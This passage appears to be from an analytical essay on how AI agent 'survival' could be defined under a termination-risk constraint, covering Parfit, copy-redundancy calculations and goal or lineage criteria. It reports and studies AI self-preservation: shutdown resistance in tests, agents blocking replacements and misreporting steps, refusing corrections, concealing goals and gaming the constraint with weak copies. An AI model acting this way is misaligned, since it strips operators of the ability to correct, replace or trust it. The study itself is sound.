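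Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate for a mind than the physical one, partly because a model draws on stored results from its processing of earlier text each time it produces a token, rather than starting from the bare transcript. By their count, once Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 64,000 connections to these stored results. If those connections are what matters, a Quine agent would lose more by clearing its context than by moving to another server. Researchers who train language models to identify with a single instance therefore have to decide whether they mean a virtual or a physical one.

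The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the links between a model's processing steps are too weak to support any lasting individual. On that view, an instance might last only as long as it takes to produce one token. A constraint requiring such an instance to survive would be impossible to meet, because the instance would be gone before anyone could restart the server.

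## The view that an agent survives if any copy survives

If an instance might last only as long as it takes to produce one token, a limit on its termination protects very little. An alternative is to say that the agent survives as long as something still carries what the process carried, such as its memories, plans and habits. A copy can carry these just as well as the original can, so on this view the agent ends only when its last copy does.

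The best-known argument for a view of this kind is about people and comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his teletransporter case, a scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica from new matter, and the replica remembers pressing the button that started the scan. Philosophers were divided over this case in the 2020 survey. Parfit thinks that whether the replica is strictly the same person matters much less than either side supposes.

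### Connectedness, continuity and what matters

Parfit starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention, or still having an earlier belief. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections and comes in degrees. It is strong if there are at least half as many connections over a day as there are in the daily lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a particular week when she was ten, but she is continuous with the girl because each day of her life was strongly connected to the day before.

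Parfit's "Relation R" is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he argues that this relation is what matters in survival. On his view, a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of linked events, so no soul or other further fact settles whether the replica is the traveller. In a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives the example of someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill and then hears that they form a copse. That person has learned something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the trees. If Parfit is right, a company that knows which processes will run, and with which memories, has no further fact to discover about whether its agent survived and has to decide which of the facts it cares about.

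Bernard Williams's main objection, as Parfit retells it, concerns a prisoner whose captor will soon cause him great pain and, during the ordeal, replace his memories and character with Napoleon's. The prisoner still seems to have every reason to dread the pain, which suggests that he would survive without any psychological continuity, as long as his brain kept working. Parfit replies with a series of operations, each replacing slightly more of a patient's cells and memories with Greta Garbo's than the last. The final operation leaves nothing of the patient, but it is hard to believe that any one small step makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the series, the question "Will that be me?" has no answer.

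Williams's case depends on the fear of pain, so it matters less to a company that wants an experiment finished than it would to someone who thought the agent could suffer.

### One original and two copies

Copying raises a problem that doesn't arise when the teletransporter makes only one replica. Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different brother's body. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. They can't both be identical to him, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are two people. Picking one would be arbitrary, so he thinks the best description is that he is neither.

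This might sound like death. But if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and the success of the other operation takes nothing away from his relation to the first recipient. To treat division as death, he writes, is "to confuse two with zero". He sums up the difference between identity and Relation R in a formula:

$$PI = R + U$$

Personal identity consists of relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity, plus uniqueness, meaning that R holds to only one future person. Since the presence of a second person doesn't alter the relation to the first, uniqueness can add little value, and R must supply most of what people want from survival.

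If the company used PI as its identity criterion, the agent would end as soon as it started a second process, so a policy of copying would have a termination risk of 1. If the second server failed to start, the agent would survive. For copying to count as protection, the company has to drop U and require only that some running process bears Relation R to the original. The rule that any copy is enough is therefore about what matters in survival, and strict identity would not support it.

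David Lewis tried to preserve the view that identity is what matters in survival. On his account, as Parfit describes it, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages and then separated. This account gives the company only limited help. If two agents share the original process before the copying, each ends when its own branch stops, and each has the same 0.65 risk of ending as before. Copying improves only the chance that at least one of them survives.

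*Fission, sameness, and survival* makes a different criticism. It argues that Relation R also holds between the two branches, so either Parfit's notion of identity is circular, Relation R is not what people ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of people "branching" has no content. For software, the criticism would imply that a process survives its deletion whenever a sibling is still running, even if the two separated long ago. Parfit (1993) thinks his argument works whether the original person is neither of the people who result from division or the question of identity has no true answer.

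### Which causes preserve the relation

Parfit allows Relation R to have any cause. Others require a reliable cause, or the normal one, which for people includes the continued existence of the brain. This choice determines whether a traveller survives teletransportation, but it matters less for software. Engineers routinely move running programs between machines, so copying may well be a normal cause of a program's continuity. If a transfer scrambles the memory 99 times in 100, the risk calculation puts the chance of survival at no more than 1 in 100, whether or not an intact copy counts as survival.

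*Fission and the Fear of Death*, a 2026 conference abstract, replaces "any cause" with a test based on James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, a later system continues an earlier one if changes made to the earlier one would carry through to the later one. For example, rewriting a memory in the first would change that memory in the second. A person survives if at least one later system passes this test.

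Another of Parfit's cases tests this view. A new scanner creates a replica on Mars but leaves the traveller alive on Earth with a fatally damaged heart. Changing the traveller's memory before the scan would have changed the replica, but no change to the traveller after the scan affects it. The replica therefore continues the person who entered the scanner but not the dying person who came out, who is right to fear death. Parfit denies that this person's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death.

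In the running example, whether a copy's survival counts as the agent's depends on when someone applies the test. Before the first period, the agent can expect to survive if any copy does. By the sixth period, the original process has five periods of history that a copy made at the start doesn't share, so if the original stops then, no such copy continues it. The company's bound covers the whole run from the beginning, so the company can count the copies as the agent's survival. An agent that applied the bound again in each period, to itself as it was then, would have to keep making new copies.

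### How many copies the company needs

Suppose for now that any running copy counts and that servers fail independently. Counting the original as one of them, the chance that all of seven copies stop during the run is

$$(1 - 0.9^{10})^7 \approx 0.0497$$

which is just inside the bound of 0.05. Six would not be enough.

Replacing losses takes far fewer servers. Suppose that three copies run in each period, and that at the end of the period the survivors restart any that stopped. The agent then ends only if all three stop in the same period, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Over ten periods the risk is

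$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10} \approx 0.010$$

| Copies, including the original | Risk without replacement | Risk if survivors replace losses each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.00001 |
| 7 | 0.0497 | 0.000001 |

Replacing lost copies works so well because losses never accumulate. Every row would still fail an almost-sure constraint, because the chance of losing all the copies is never zero.

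### Runs with no end date

If lost copies are replaced, three copies meet the bound for 51 periods, four for 512 and five for about 5,100. Each extra copy allows a run about ten times as long, but no fixed number of copies meets the bound indefinitely. If μ is the chance of losing one copy in a period, the chance of losing all N copies in the same period is fixed at μ^N, so over a long enough run they are almost certain to end, as a single instance is.

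Sandberg and Armstrong therefore let the number of copies grow. Writing N(t) for the number in period t, and assuming independent risks and quick replacement, the chance of surviving for ever is

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - \mu^{N(t)}\right)$$

A product like this stays above zero if every factor is above zero and the risks μ^N(t) have a finite sum. Adding one copy per period is more than enough, because μ + μ² + μ³ and so on has a finite sum. Logarithmic growth, which is much slower, can also be enough. If N(t) = log_a(t), the risk in period t is

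$$\mu^{\log_a t} = t^{\log_a \mu} = t^{-b}, \qquad b = \frac{\ln(1/\mu)}{\ln a}$$

The sum of t^(−b) over all periods is finite only when b > 1, which requires a < 1/μ. The number of copies grows only if a > 1, so the two conditions together require 1 < a < 1/μ.

The formula needs an added constant because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Without the constant, there would be no copies in the first period, which would make the first factor, and therefore the whole product, zero. Sandberg and Armstrong's proof allows any bounded addition.

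In the running example μ is 0.1, so a must be between 1 and 10. Suppose the agent starts with two copies and a is the square root of 10. The agent then adds two copies each time t becomes ten times as large, with the number of copies rounded up in between. The risk in period t is at most 0.01/t², and the risks over all periods sum to less than 0.017. The company could drop its end date and still meet the bound, with eight copies in period 1,000 and fourteen in period one million. If a were 10, the agent would add only one copy for each tenfold increase in t, which is just too slow to meet the bound because the sum of 1/t grows without limit.

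Physics eventually limits an agent's ability to survive by copying itself. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that copies take up matter and can't spread faster than light, that the expansion of the universe will put distant matter out of reach, and that matter may in the end become too unstable to store anything. These limits are too remote to matter much to a company running a ten-period experiment.

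### Risks that copies share

Servers don't always fail independently. Suppose that some event, such as a regional power failure or an order to delete every copy, has a 1% chance of ending all the copies in any period. The risk over the run is then at least

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

which is nearly twice the bound, however many copies there are. If the company uses three copies with replacement, the chance of such an event has to be below about 0.4% per period. Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks like this one to matter more in practice than the chance that every copy has separate bad luck at once.

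Partial correlation is easier to deal with. In one of their examples, a fraction r of the copies survive or fail together and the rest are independent. The linked copies together count as only one, so matching N independent copies takes (N − 1)/(1 − r) copies in total. If half the company's copies were in one building with a single power supply, it would need twelve to match seven independent ones. Even if correlation required squaring the number of copies, the number would grow only as the square of a logarithm. But if the risk to the whole group never falls towards zero as copies are added, no number of copies gives a chance of surviving forever. A large collection might also attract attackers, so adding copies could increase the danger to each one.

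Copies by definition run the same program, so an input that crashes one may crash them all. Using different programs would reduce this risk, but the resulting systems would be successors rather than copies.

The system that manages the copies can also fail. It may not detect that a copy has stopped, or it may replace it with a damaged one. If replacement never works, the risk with three copies is 0.28 rather than 0.010. The company could tolerate up to about a 15% chance that replacement is broken from the start before the total risk exceeds 0.05. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent management systems, with a further system to replace those that fail. They accept that a flaw in the overall design could still make all of these systems fail.

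A management system can also make too many copies. Khalesi and Bitar (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Decentralized Self-Regulating Random Walks*, study tokens that move around a network in which some nodes delete them. Each node duplicates a token, passes it on or terminates it, based only on the time since a token last visited. The population stays stable only if duplication outpaces deletion when tokens are scarce, and deletion, accidental and deliberate together, outpaces duplication when they are plentiful. A similar scheme for AI agents might therefore routinely terminate healthy copies. This would be harmless on the view that an agent survives if any copy does, but on the instance view each termination would be fatal to an instance. Meeting the stability conditions doesn't guarantee that any token survives, because they concern average rates. If the population stays below a fixed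 ceiling and every token can be lost, bad luck will eventually remove them all, for the same reason that a constant number of backups eventually fails.

### When losing copies is part of the plan

Some designers want an agent that treats its copies as expendable. Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took the idea from mobile wireless networks, which can send duplicates of a packet of data so that at least one arrives in time. Their agent faces a task in which even the best actions often fail, and it can make several copies of itself, which then work without communicating. Every copy adds to the cost, but only the best copy's result counts. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the total return is

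$$G = \sum_j C_j + \max_j R_j$$

where C_j is the cost of copy j, written as a negative number, and R_j is its result. If the result is 1 for a copy that survives and 0 for one that doesn't, the second term is 1 whenever at least one copy survives. That is the rule that any copy will do, written as a reward.

The test environment is a grid with three bridges. One is short and narrow, another is long and wide, and the third is in between. At the start, the agent chooses how many copies to send, up to three, and which bridges they take. Random sideways steps can make a copy fall off. A fall incurs a penalty, but the task still succeeds if another copy gets across.

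Spare copies also change which risks are worth taking. In a simpler example, Wolfe and colleagues compare an option that yields about 10 every time with one that yields 5 on average but varies enormously. A single agent does better with the steady option. Two copies do best if both choose the variable one, because the better of their two results averages 22, compared with 11 if both choose the steady one. An agent that meets the company's bound by copying might similarly let each copy take risks that a single process would avoid. The company may accept this unless each copy also handles expensive equipment.

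One version of the grid includes a common-mode risk, in which a randomly chosen bridge is broken and every copy that takes it fails. With no other danger, two copies on the same bridge would both fail one time in three, while two on different bridges could not both fail. Spreading copies across bridges can therefore matter as much as making more of them.

Costs also give the agent a reason to stop copying, which a survival constraint alone does not. Suppose that a finished experiment is worth 100 to the company and each server costs 3. Without replacement, the sixth copy adds about 4.1 to the expected value and the seventh about 2.7, so an agent that only weighed costs against results would stop at six and accept a risk of 0.076. To meet a bound of 0.05, it would have to pay for a seventh.

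### Copies that drift apart

At the moment of copying, two processes can be in exactly the same state, and some theorists would then treat them as interchangeable. The 2026 revision of Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* describes Markus Müller's framework for predicting what an observer will experience next. The framework treats all physical versions of the same momentary state alike, but Sienicki adds that this does not settle whether two such versions are the same person.

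The copies soon receive different inputs. One might analyse the morning's readings and another the afternoon's, and by the tenth period they might disagree about what the experiment shows. Any agent that identifies with its copies, such as Orseau's copy-centred agent, needs some rule for how different a copy can become and still count as the same agent.

Parfit's two relations, psychological continuity and connectedness, suggest different rules. A rule based on continuity would count every copy, however far it had drifted, because each reached its present state from the original by small steps. Connectedness, which Parfit considers more important, fades as old memories and intentions disappear. A company that wanted a strict rule could require two copies to share at least half their memories of the experiment. Copies made before the first period would then stop counting as copies of each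 other after one period, while copies made at the end of the fifth would still qualify at the end of the tenth. If all the other copies had drifted too far from a process, it would go back to protecting only itself, even if six other servers were still running.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, replaces the cut-off with a sliding scale. The weight that a mind in state a should give to the welfare of a mind in state b is roughly proportional to

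$$2^{-K(b \mid a)}$$

where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces b when given a. Each additional bit of difference halves the weight. A thousand characters of unpredictable text could amount to 8,000 bits, so a copy that had read them would count for almost nothing compared with an exact duplicate. But the process's own future state would suffer the same discount after reading as much, so the formula gives it no special reason to prefer itself to a copy. It would also be hard to use in a constraint, because no general procedure can compute K.

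The company could prevent drift by overwriting every copy's memory with that of one copy at the end of each period. The other copies would then lose whatever they had learned in that period, much as a Quine agent loses its working memory when it renews itself.

### Retired models and stored weights

So far, a copy has meant a running process. A broader version of the view also counts stored parameters, or weights. This version is relevant to real systems because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to preserve weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it commits to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is that, in tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement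 and had no other recourse.

Retiring a model normally means that the company stops running it for the public. If the agent survives only while a copy is running, it ends when the last process stops. If stored weights are enough, retirement does not end the agent, and a survival constraint could hold through any number of retirements. The constraint would be satisfied only trivially if the designer had wanted the model to keep working.

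It is also doubtful that a stored file preserves what Parfit thinks matters. Weights hold a model's general knowledge and dispositions, but they don't record what a particular instance did during an experiment. That may not be decisive, since Parfit accepts that a person can survive complete amnesia if enough of their character and other traits remain. A bigger difficulty is that Relation R connects a person to someone in the future, and a file that nobody runs never becomes anyone. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights but has not promised to run them. Its documentation page *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again.

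Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 has therefore survived retirement even if only running copies count. Anthropic has not committed to keeping every retired model available, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

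The promise to preserve weights also has a common-mode risk, since it lasts only as long as Anthropic does. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that this ties the models' fortunes to the company's, and suggests a commitment to have others take over the weights if Anthropic fails. Having a second organisation keep its own copy might reduce that risk, but storing more copies at Anthropic would not.

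## The view that an agent survives through its successors or its goals

Storing a retired model's weights keeps an agent going only if the weights contain whatever made it that agent. Arbel and colleagues doubt that weights always do. Discussing Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, they argue that an offer to preserve something can persuade an AI to accept shutdown only if what is preserved shares the AI's goals. If they are right, a new system with the agent's goals might do more to keep the agent going than a perfect copy of its weights.

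### Why goals might matter more than one implementation

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes intermediate aims that would help almost any intelligent agent, whatever its final goal. One is self-preservation. If an agent's goal lies in the future, the agent can help to achieve it by still being around, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Another is "goal-content integrity", or keeping its final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to work towards a goal in the future if it still has that goal then.

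Bostrom thinks that goal-content integrity is "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". People seem to be a counterexample only because survival is usually one of their final goals. Software that can easily switch bodies or copy itself exactly may gain little by protecting any particular implementation. If a duplicate would run the company's experiment equally well, the agent has little reason to defend the first server. Advanced agents might also swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities, until they resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. An observer might then learn more by following "teleological threads", which trace a final goal from one process to the next, than by following bodies or memories.

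Bostrom's view is more cautious than saying that an AI survives if its goals do. He proposes the threads only "for some purposes", and writes that in such scenarios goal-continuity might be said to be "a key aspect of survival", which leaves room for other aspects. His argument is also about what an agent has reason to protect, so someone who thinks an agent survives only while its process runs could accept all of it and conclude that a rational agent will sometimes have good reason to let itself end.

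An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Bostrom's argument gives a different reason for ranking goal preservation above survival. An agent needs to keep its final goal whatever that goal is, but how much it needs to survive depends on the goal. This reason would apply even to an agent that could not copy itself, whereas Bostrom's depends on copying being easy.

A little evidence suggests that having copies affects how current models behave. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the machine held the only copy of them, as Bostrom's argument would predict. But the same sentence of the prompt also said that the models would never run again, so it's hard to tell which statement had the effect.

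### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to resist anyone trying to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls the utility function, which scores possible outcomes, the "most precious part" of such a system. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he expected systems to copy their utility functions and lock the copies in safe places.

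Omohundro, like Bostrom, thinks duplicates reduce the damage from losing one system. An agent can spread copies across different places or create "proxy agents" that promote the same goals. But he expects each system to keep protecting itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. This concern is serious for successors and smaller for Bostrom's exact duplicates, although even they can diverge later. If the company's agent thinks its successor may abandon the experiment, it has a reason to keep its own process running.

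It also matters whether the robot wants chess games won or wants to win them itself. Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if it counts as achieved only when the agent achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, a robot with an indexical goal of winning at chess does not achieve it when another robot wins, even if that robot is its copy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains self-preservation by saying that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. If the goal isn't indexical, this reason no longer applies once a more capable system with the same goal exists.

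Identifying an agent with its goal is also a problem when the goal is indexical, meaning that it refers to the agent itself. To tell whether "I win at chess" has come true, an observer must first know which system "I" refers to. Answering "whichever system has this goal" is circular, because two rival robots can each have the goal "I win at chess", and telling their goals apart requires already knowing which robot each "I" refers to. Identifying an agent with its goal therefore makes sense only for goals that don't mention the agent.

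### Lineage and goal as separate criteria

These arguments lead back to the lineage criterion, which counts anything descended from the agent as the same agent, and the goal criterion, which counts anything pursuing the same objective. As Hao and Ho define them, changing one member of a lineage does not change the agent, while replacing the objective produces a different individual. The two criteria are easy to confuse because a faithful successor satisfies both, but other events can leave only one satisfied.

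| Event | Lineage criterion | Goal criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The process stops after a successor takes over the experiment | Survives | Survives |
| The process stops, leaving a descendant that has some other objective, and nobody else pursues the old one | Survives | Ends |
| The process stops with no descendants, while another company's system pursues the same objective | Ends | Survives |
| An operator gives the process a new objective, and nobody else pursues the old one | Survives | Ends |

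The criteria also give an agent different reasons to interfere with its operators. Under a lineage criterion, the agent can accept almost any change to its goals but has to resist an order to delete its whole lineage. Under a goal criterion, it can accept deletion if another system has the same objective, but may have to resist even a harmless revision of its instructions.

### A weak descendant, or a stranger with the same objective

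In the running example, seven independent copies, including the original, were just enough to meet the company's bound of 0.05. Under a lineage criterion, the agent survives as long as one descendant does, however little that descendant can do. The agent can therefore replace the six extra copies, which could have continued the experiment, with small models that it has trained on a few of its own reports. These models can send a status message but can't operate the laboratory equipment. If each runs on an equally unreliable server, the risk that the lineage ends is the same as it was with seven real copies. The chance that the experiment stops early is still 0.65, because the experiment depends entirely on the original process. Small models are also cheaper to run, so an agent that weighed costs would choose them over real copies. The company could require that a descendant be able to run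 the experiment, but then survival would depend on ability, when the criterion was supposed to make it depend on descent. It is also difficult to decide which systems the agent has built.

The goal criterion can be even easier to satisfy. Suppose that a university already has a system with the same objective as the company's agent, and that there is a 4% chance of the university dropping the project during the ten periods. The agent ends only if nobody pursues the objective, so its risk of termination can't exceed 0.04. This is true even if an operator deletes the original process in the first period or the agent switches itself off to save electricity, although either event would end the company's experiment. With a popular objective such as winning at chess (for anyone, not just the robot), the constraint would be satisfied before anyone switched the agent on.

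The goal criterion also doesn't require the remaining system to be good at its task. A program that tries to start the experiment every hour and always fails is still pursuing the objective. Bostrom's agent would not be satisfied with such a program, because it wants its goal to stay in force to make success more likely, and this program adds almost nothing to the chance of success. If a designer turns Bostrom's observation into an identity criterion, the agent counts as surviving when a remaining system pursues its goal, even if that system has almost no chance of achieving it.

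A company using the goal criterion would also struggle to tell whether its agent had ended. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Deliberate concealment could make this worse. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose, such as adopting the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make a deal. The IEET essay treats this as odd and suggests that the agent would keep its old goals "in reserve" while presenting false ones to its partners. An observer who was deceived would then wrongly record that the agent had ended.

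Bostrom's other situations include an agent that wants to become compassionate, and one that deletes part of its goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. If an agent is its goals, both have reason to end themselves, or at least to lose part of themselves. Omohundro describes a defeated military system that avoids destruction by accepting changes that preserve some of its goals. If survival required exactly the same goals, this compromise would be as fatal as destruction. Most people would probably count it as partial survival, but the company then has to say how much of the original must remain.

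### Fourteen successors

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asks whether systems will still behave as people intended after many generations of self-improvement. A similarity test applied at each generation gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose that the company's agent follows 100 rules when it runs the experiment. Each successor keeps 95 of its predecessor's rules and replaces the other five with new ones. The company accepts a successor as the same agent if it shares at least 95% of its predecessor's rules, so every successor passes. If the five discarded rules are a random selection each time, the average share of the original rules left after n successors is

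$$0.95^n$$

| Successor | Rules shared with its predecessor | Original rules left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95 | 95 |
| 5th | 95 | 77 |
| 10th | 95 | 60 |
| 13th | 95 | 51 |
| 14th | 95 | 49 |
| 50th | 95 | 8 |
| 90th | 95 | 1 |

If each successor discarded rules at random, the fourteenth would be the first to have fewer than half the original rules on average. If each discarded only its predecessor's newest rules, 95 of the originals would last indefinitely. If each discarded only original rules, 30 would be left after fourteen successors and none after twenty. All of these histories pass the step-by-step test.

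If each system in a chain is 95% similar to the one before it, the last may still be less than 95% similar to the first. A successor can therefore pass the test at every step but fail a comparison with the original. The step-by-step test requires only an unbroken chain, like Parfit's psychological continuity, while the comparison with the original is closer to his connectedness. Arbel and colleagues raise the same problem with an agent that begins as one Claude model and gradually acquires updated weights, a different system prompt (its standing instructions) and new conversations. They think appealing to psychological continuity does not settle how much change an agent can survive.

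The step-by-step test is convenient because the company only has to compare each version with the previous one, but it places no limit on the total change. An agent aiming to become something quite different could do so in ninety steps that each pass. The test also goes badly wrong if the company notices the drift and tries to undo it. A backup of the original shares only about 49 rules with the fourteenth successor, so restoring it in one step would count as a termination, even though every stage of the drift passed. An agent under a survival constraint would then have reason to prevent the restoration.

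Comparing every successor with the original avoids this, if the company has kept a record of the original. If the threshold is half, a typical line of successors fails at the fourteenth, even though that step was no larger than any of the thirteen before it. For the hundredth successor to retain half the rules on average, each one would have to keep about 99.3% of its predecessor's, which leaves little room for improvement. Correcting a mistake in the original also counts as a change, so an agent close to the threshold has a reason to refuse corrections that its operators want.

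A better version might protect the goals and let everything else change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains why a self-improving system would do this. A modification that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, from then on. Its successors will also try to modify themselves, so the system has to make its present goals very clear before they do. In effect, each successor's goals are compared with the original goals, while its skills and memories can improve without limit. This depends on someone writing the goals down accurately, which is much easier for chess than for most of what people want from an AI agent.

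Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails at a goal it still has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper adapts their example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. On their argument, she can ignore the button without being irrational, because by the second day she no longer wants the wall painted. The critic replies that her mistake comes on the first day, when she still has the goal and makes a choice that will defeat it. That seems right if she wants a blue wall, but if she only wants it to be blue for as long as she cares about it, she loses nothing by letting the goal go.

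Another way to put the difference, from the same discussion, is as two sums that an agent might try to maximise:

$$E\left[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad E\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t. The sum on the left scores every future state by the values the agent has now, at time t₀, and the sum on the right scores each state by the values the agent has when that state occurs. An agent maximising the sum on the right would want to give itself very easy goals at once. A goal criterion must also specify which objective it refers to. A change of objective can end the agent if the criterion refers to the objective at the start of the run, but not if it refers to whatever objective the agent currently has.

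### If the company only wanted the experiment finished

The best defence of this view begins by asking what the constraint was for. A company that wanted its experiment carried on would be happy with a faithful successor and should not mind that the original process has stopped. Its mistake was to write a constraint about the agent's termination when it could have written one about the task:

$$P(\text{experiment unfinished after ten periods}) \le 0.05$$

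Weak descendants don't help to meet this limit, and another system with the same objective helps only if it actually delivers the results. A good successor does help, but it has to be very reliable. Suppose that the successor's server has a 0.005 chance of failure per period and that the successor itself abandons the experiment with probability q. The limit then requires

$$1 - 0.995^{10}(1 - q) \le 0.05$$

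so q can be no more than about 0.1%. A lineage criterion would have allowed any value of q. With a 5% chance of abandonment, the risk of an unfinished experiment is about 0.096, nearly twice the limit. The agent could still comply by keeping its own process and one copy at work alongside the successor, since the chance that all three fail, if they fail independently, is about 0.041. Omohundro's reason for self-protection therefore remains, but the agent now protects its process only as far as the experiment needs it.

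If an agent blocks a competent replacement and the experiment fails as a result, it has violated a constraint on the task, but the same behaviour could comply with a constraint on the original process. *SurvAIval* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tested 15 models in scenarios where an agent makes decisions that affect itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. The agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for one model to 64% for another. They often blocked what the person they worked for wanted, and sometimes promised a step they never took. Successors also bring dangers, since some of the models Hao and Ho trained preferred to set up a successor as their own continuation when the operator wanted the successor to follow the operator.

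Making this defence means conceding that the lineage and goal criteria were poor substitutes for what the company wanted. A constraint on the task needs no identity criterion, so it doesn't support the claim that the agent survives in its successor. It only makes the claim unnecessary for a company that doesn't care whether it does. Some companies might care, because the original process may have noticed something about the experiment that it never wrote down, or because they may think the process itself could matter morally. Finishing the experiment would protect neither the unrecorded observation nor the process, so these companies would still need a constraint that refers to the original process.

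## How much depends on the formula and how much on the definition

A company that still wants to limit its agent's own termination has to choose a formula for the limit and a definition of the fatal set. To compare their effects, suppose, as before, that three copies, including the original, run the experiment and restore any losses at the end of each period. One column of the table adds a 1% chance per period of a shared shock that stops all three copies at once. The figures in brackets are risks per period in the top row and over ten periods in the other two rows.

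| Constraint | Only the original process counts | Any of three restored copies counts | Any copy counts, with a 1% shared shock | The goal counts, in a system that cannot end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 in each period | Fails (0.1) | Passes (0.001) | Passes (0.011) | Passes (0) |
| At most 0.05 over the whole run | Fails (0.65) | Passes (0.010) | Fails (0.105) | Passes (0) |
| Exactly zero | Fails (0.65) | Fails (0.010) | Fails (0.105) | Passes (0) |

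Apart from the shock, the servers behave the same way throughout the table. Changing only the definition can therefore affect the results more than any change of formula. The agent fails all three constraints if only the original process counts, and passes all three if the goal counts.

The zeros in the goal column come from a stipulation, since any physical system can end. The company would have to write something like "the agent exists as long as its goal does" and then attribute the goal to something that cannot stop, such as an abstract description of an ideal experimenter. No policy could then reach the fatal set, so the constraint would not rule out any policy.

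This definition is extreme, and an equally extreme formula could have the same effect. A bound of 1, for example, also turns every failure in the table into a pass. But any reader can see that a bound of 1 permits everything, and may miss this in a definition that looks like a thoughtful account of identity.

The formula matters when copies count. With the shared shock, the agent passes the per-period limit and fails the whole-run limit, although both are set at 0.05. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, warn that an acceptable risk at each step can add up to a high risk over a whole mission. Here, a risk of 0.05 in each period would come to about 0.40 over ten periods. If the company lowered the per-period limit to about 0.0051, which comes to 0.05 over the run, the top two rows of the table would give the same results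 in every column. They therefore differ more because of the number than because of the formula's form.

The whole-run and per-period limits still differ when the risk varies between periods. Suppose the company moves all three processes to a new building in the first period, with a 0.02 chance of losing them all, and the risk is 0.001 in each period after that. The risk over the run is about 0.029, which meets the whole-run limit, but the move breaks a per-period limit of 0.0051. A whole-run limit lets the agent take most of its risk in one period if that makes the rest of the run safer.

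### Copies and a probability of exactly zero

Copying never satisfies an almost-sure constraint if all the copies can stop in the same period. With N copies, the chance of this is 0.1^N per period, which is above zero for any finite N. An agent that keeps adding copies forever still has some chance of losing them all in the first period.

Castellano and colleagues' method for almost-sure constraints shows why making a bad outcome unlikely isn't enough to satisfy one. For each action, their algorithm finds the worst outcome that has any chance of happening, however small, and uses it to work out how much damage the agent must be able to tolerate. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer even if every positive probability in its estimate is wrong, as long as the estimate gives zero probability to exactly the outcomes that can't happen.

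Extra copies make a violation harder to notice. In Castellano's analysis, the number of observations that guarantees a good enough estimate is inversely proportional to the smallest positive probability. If the company watched three restored copies for 1,000 periods, there would be about a 37% chance that it never saw all three stop together. With six copies, the chance that it never saw all six stop together would be 99.9%. The company could easily conclude from such a record that total loss was impossible.

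An exception occurs when failures cannot overlap. If the only danger were scheduled maintenance that took down one server at a time, and each process restarted before the next server went down, copies on two servers would never be down together. They would satisfy the almost-sure constraint without an unusual definition. But the company's servers also have power cuts and hardware faults, which can coincide.

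That leaves redefinition as the only way for the company's agent to reach zero, and most of the broader definitions don't go far enough, because the file on the backup disk could still be lost and the university with the same objective could still drop its project. Only a definition whose fatal states can't be reached would work. The strictest formula therefore gives an agent, or a designer who has to show compliance, the strongest reason to tamper with the definition.

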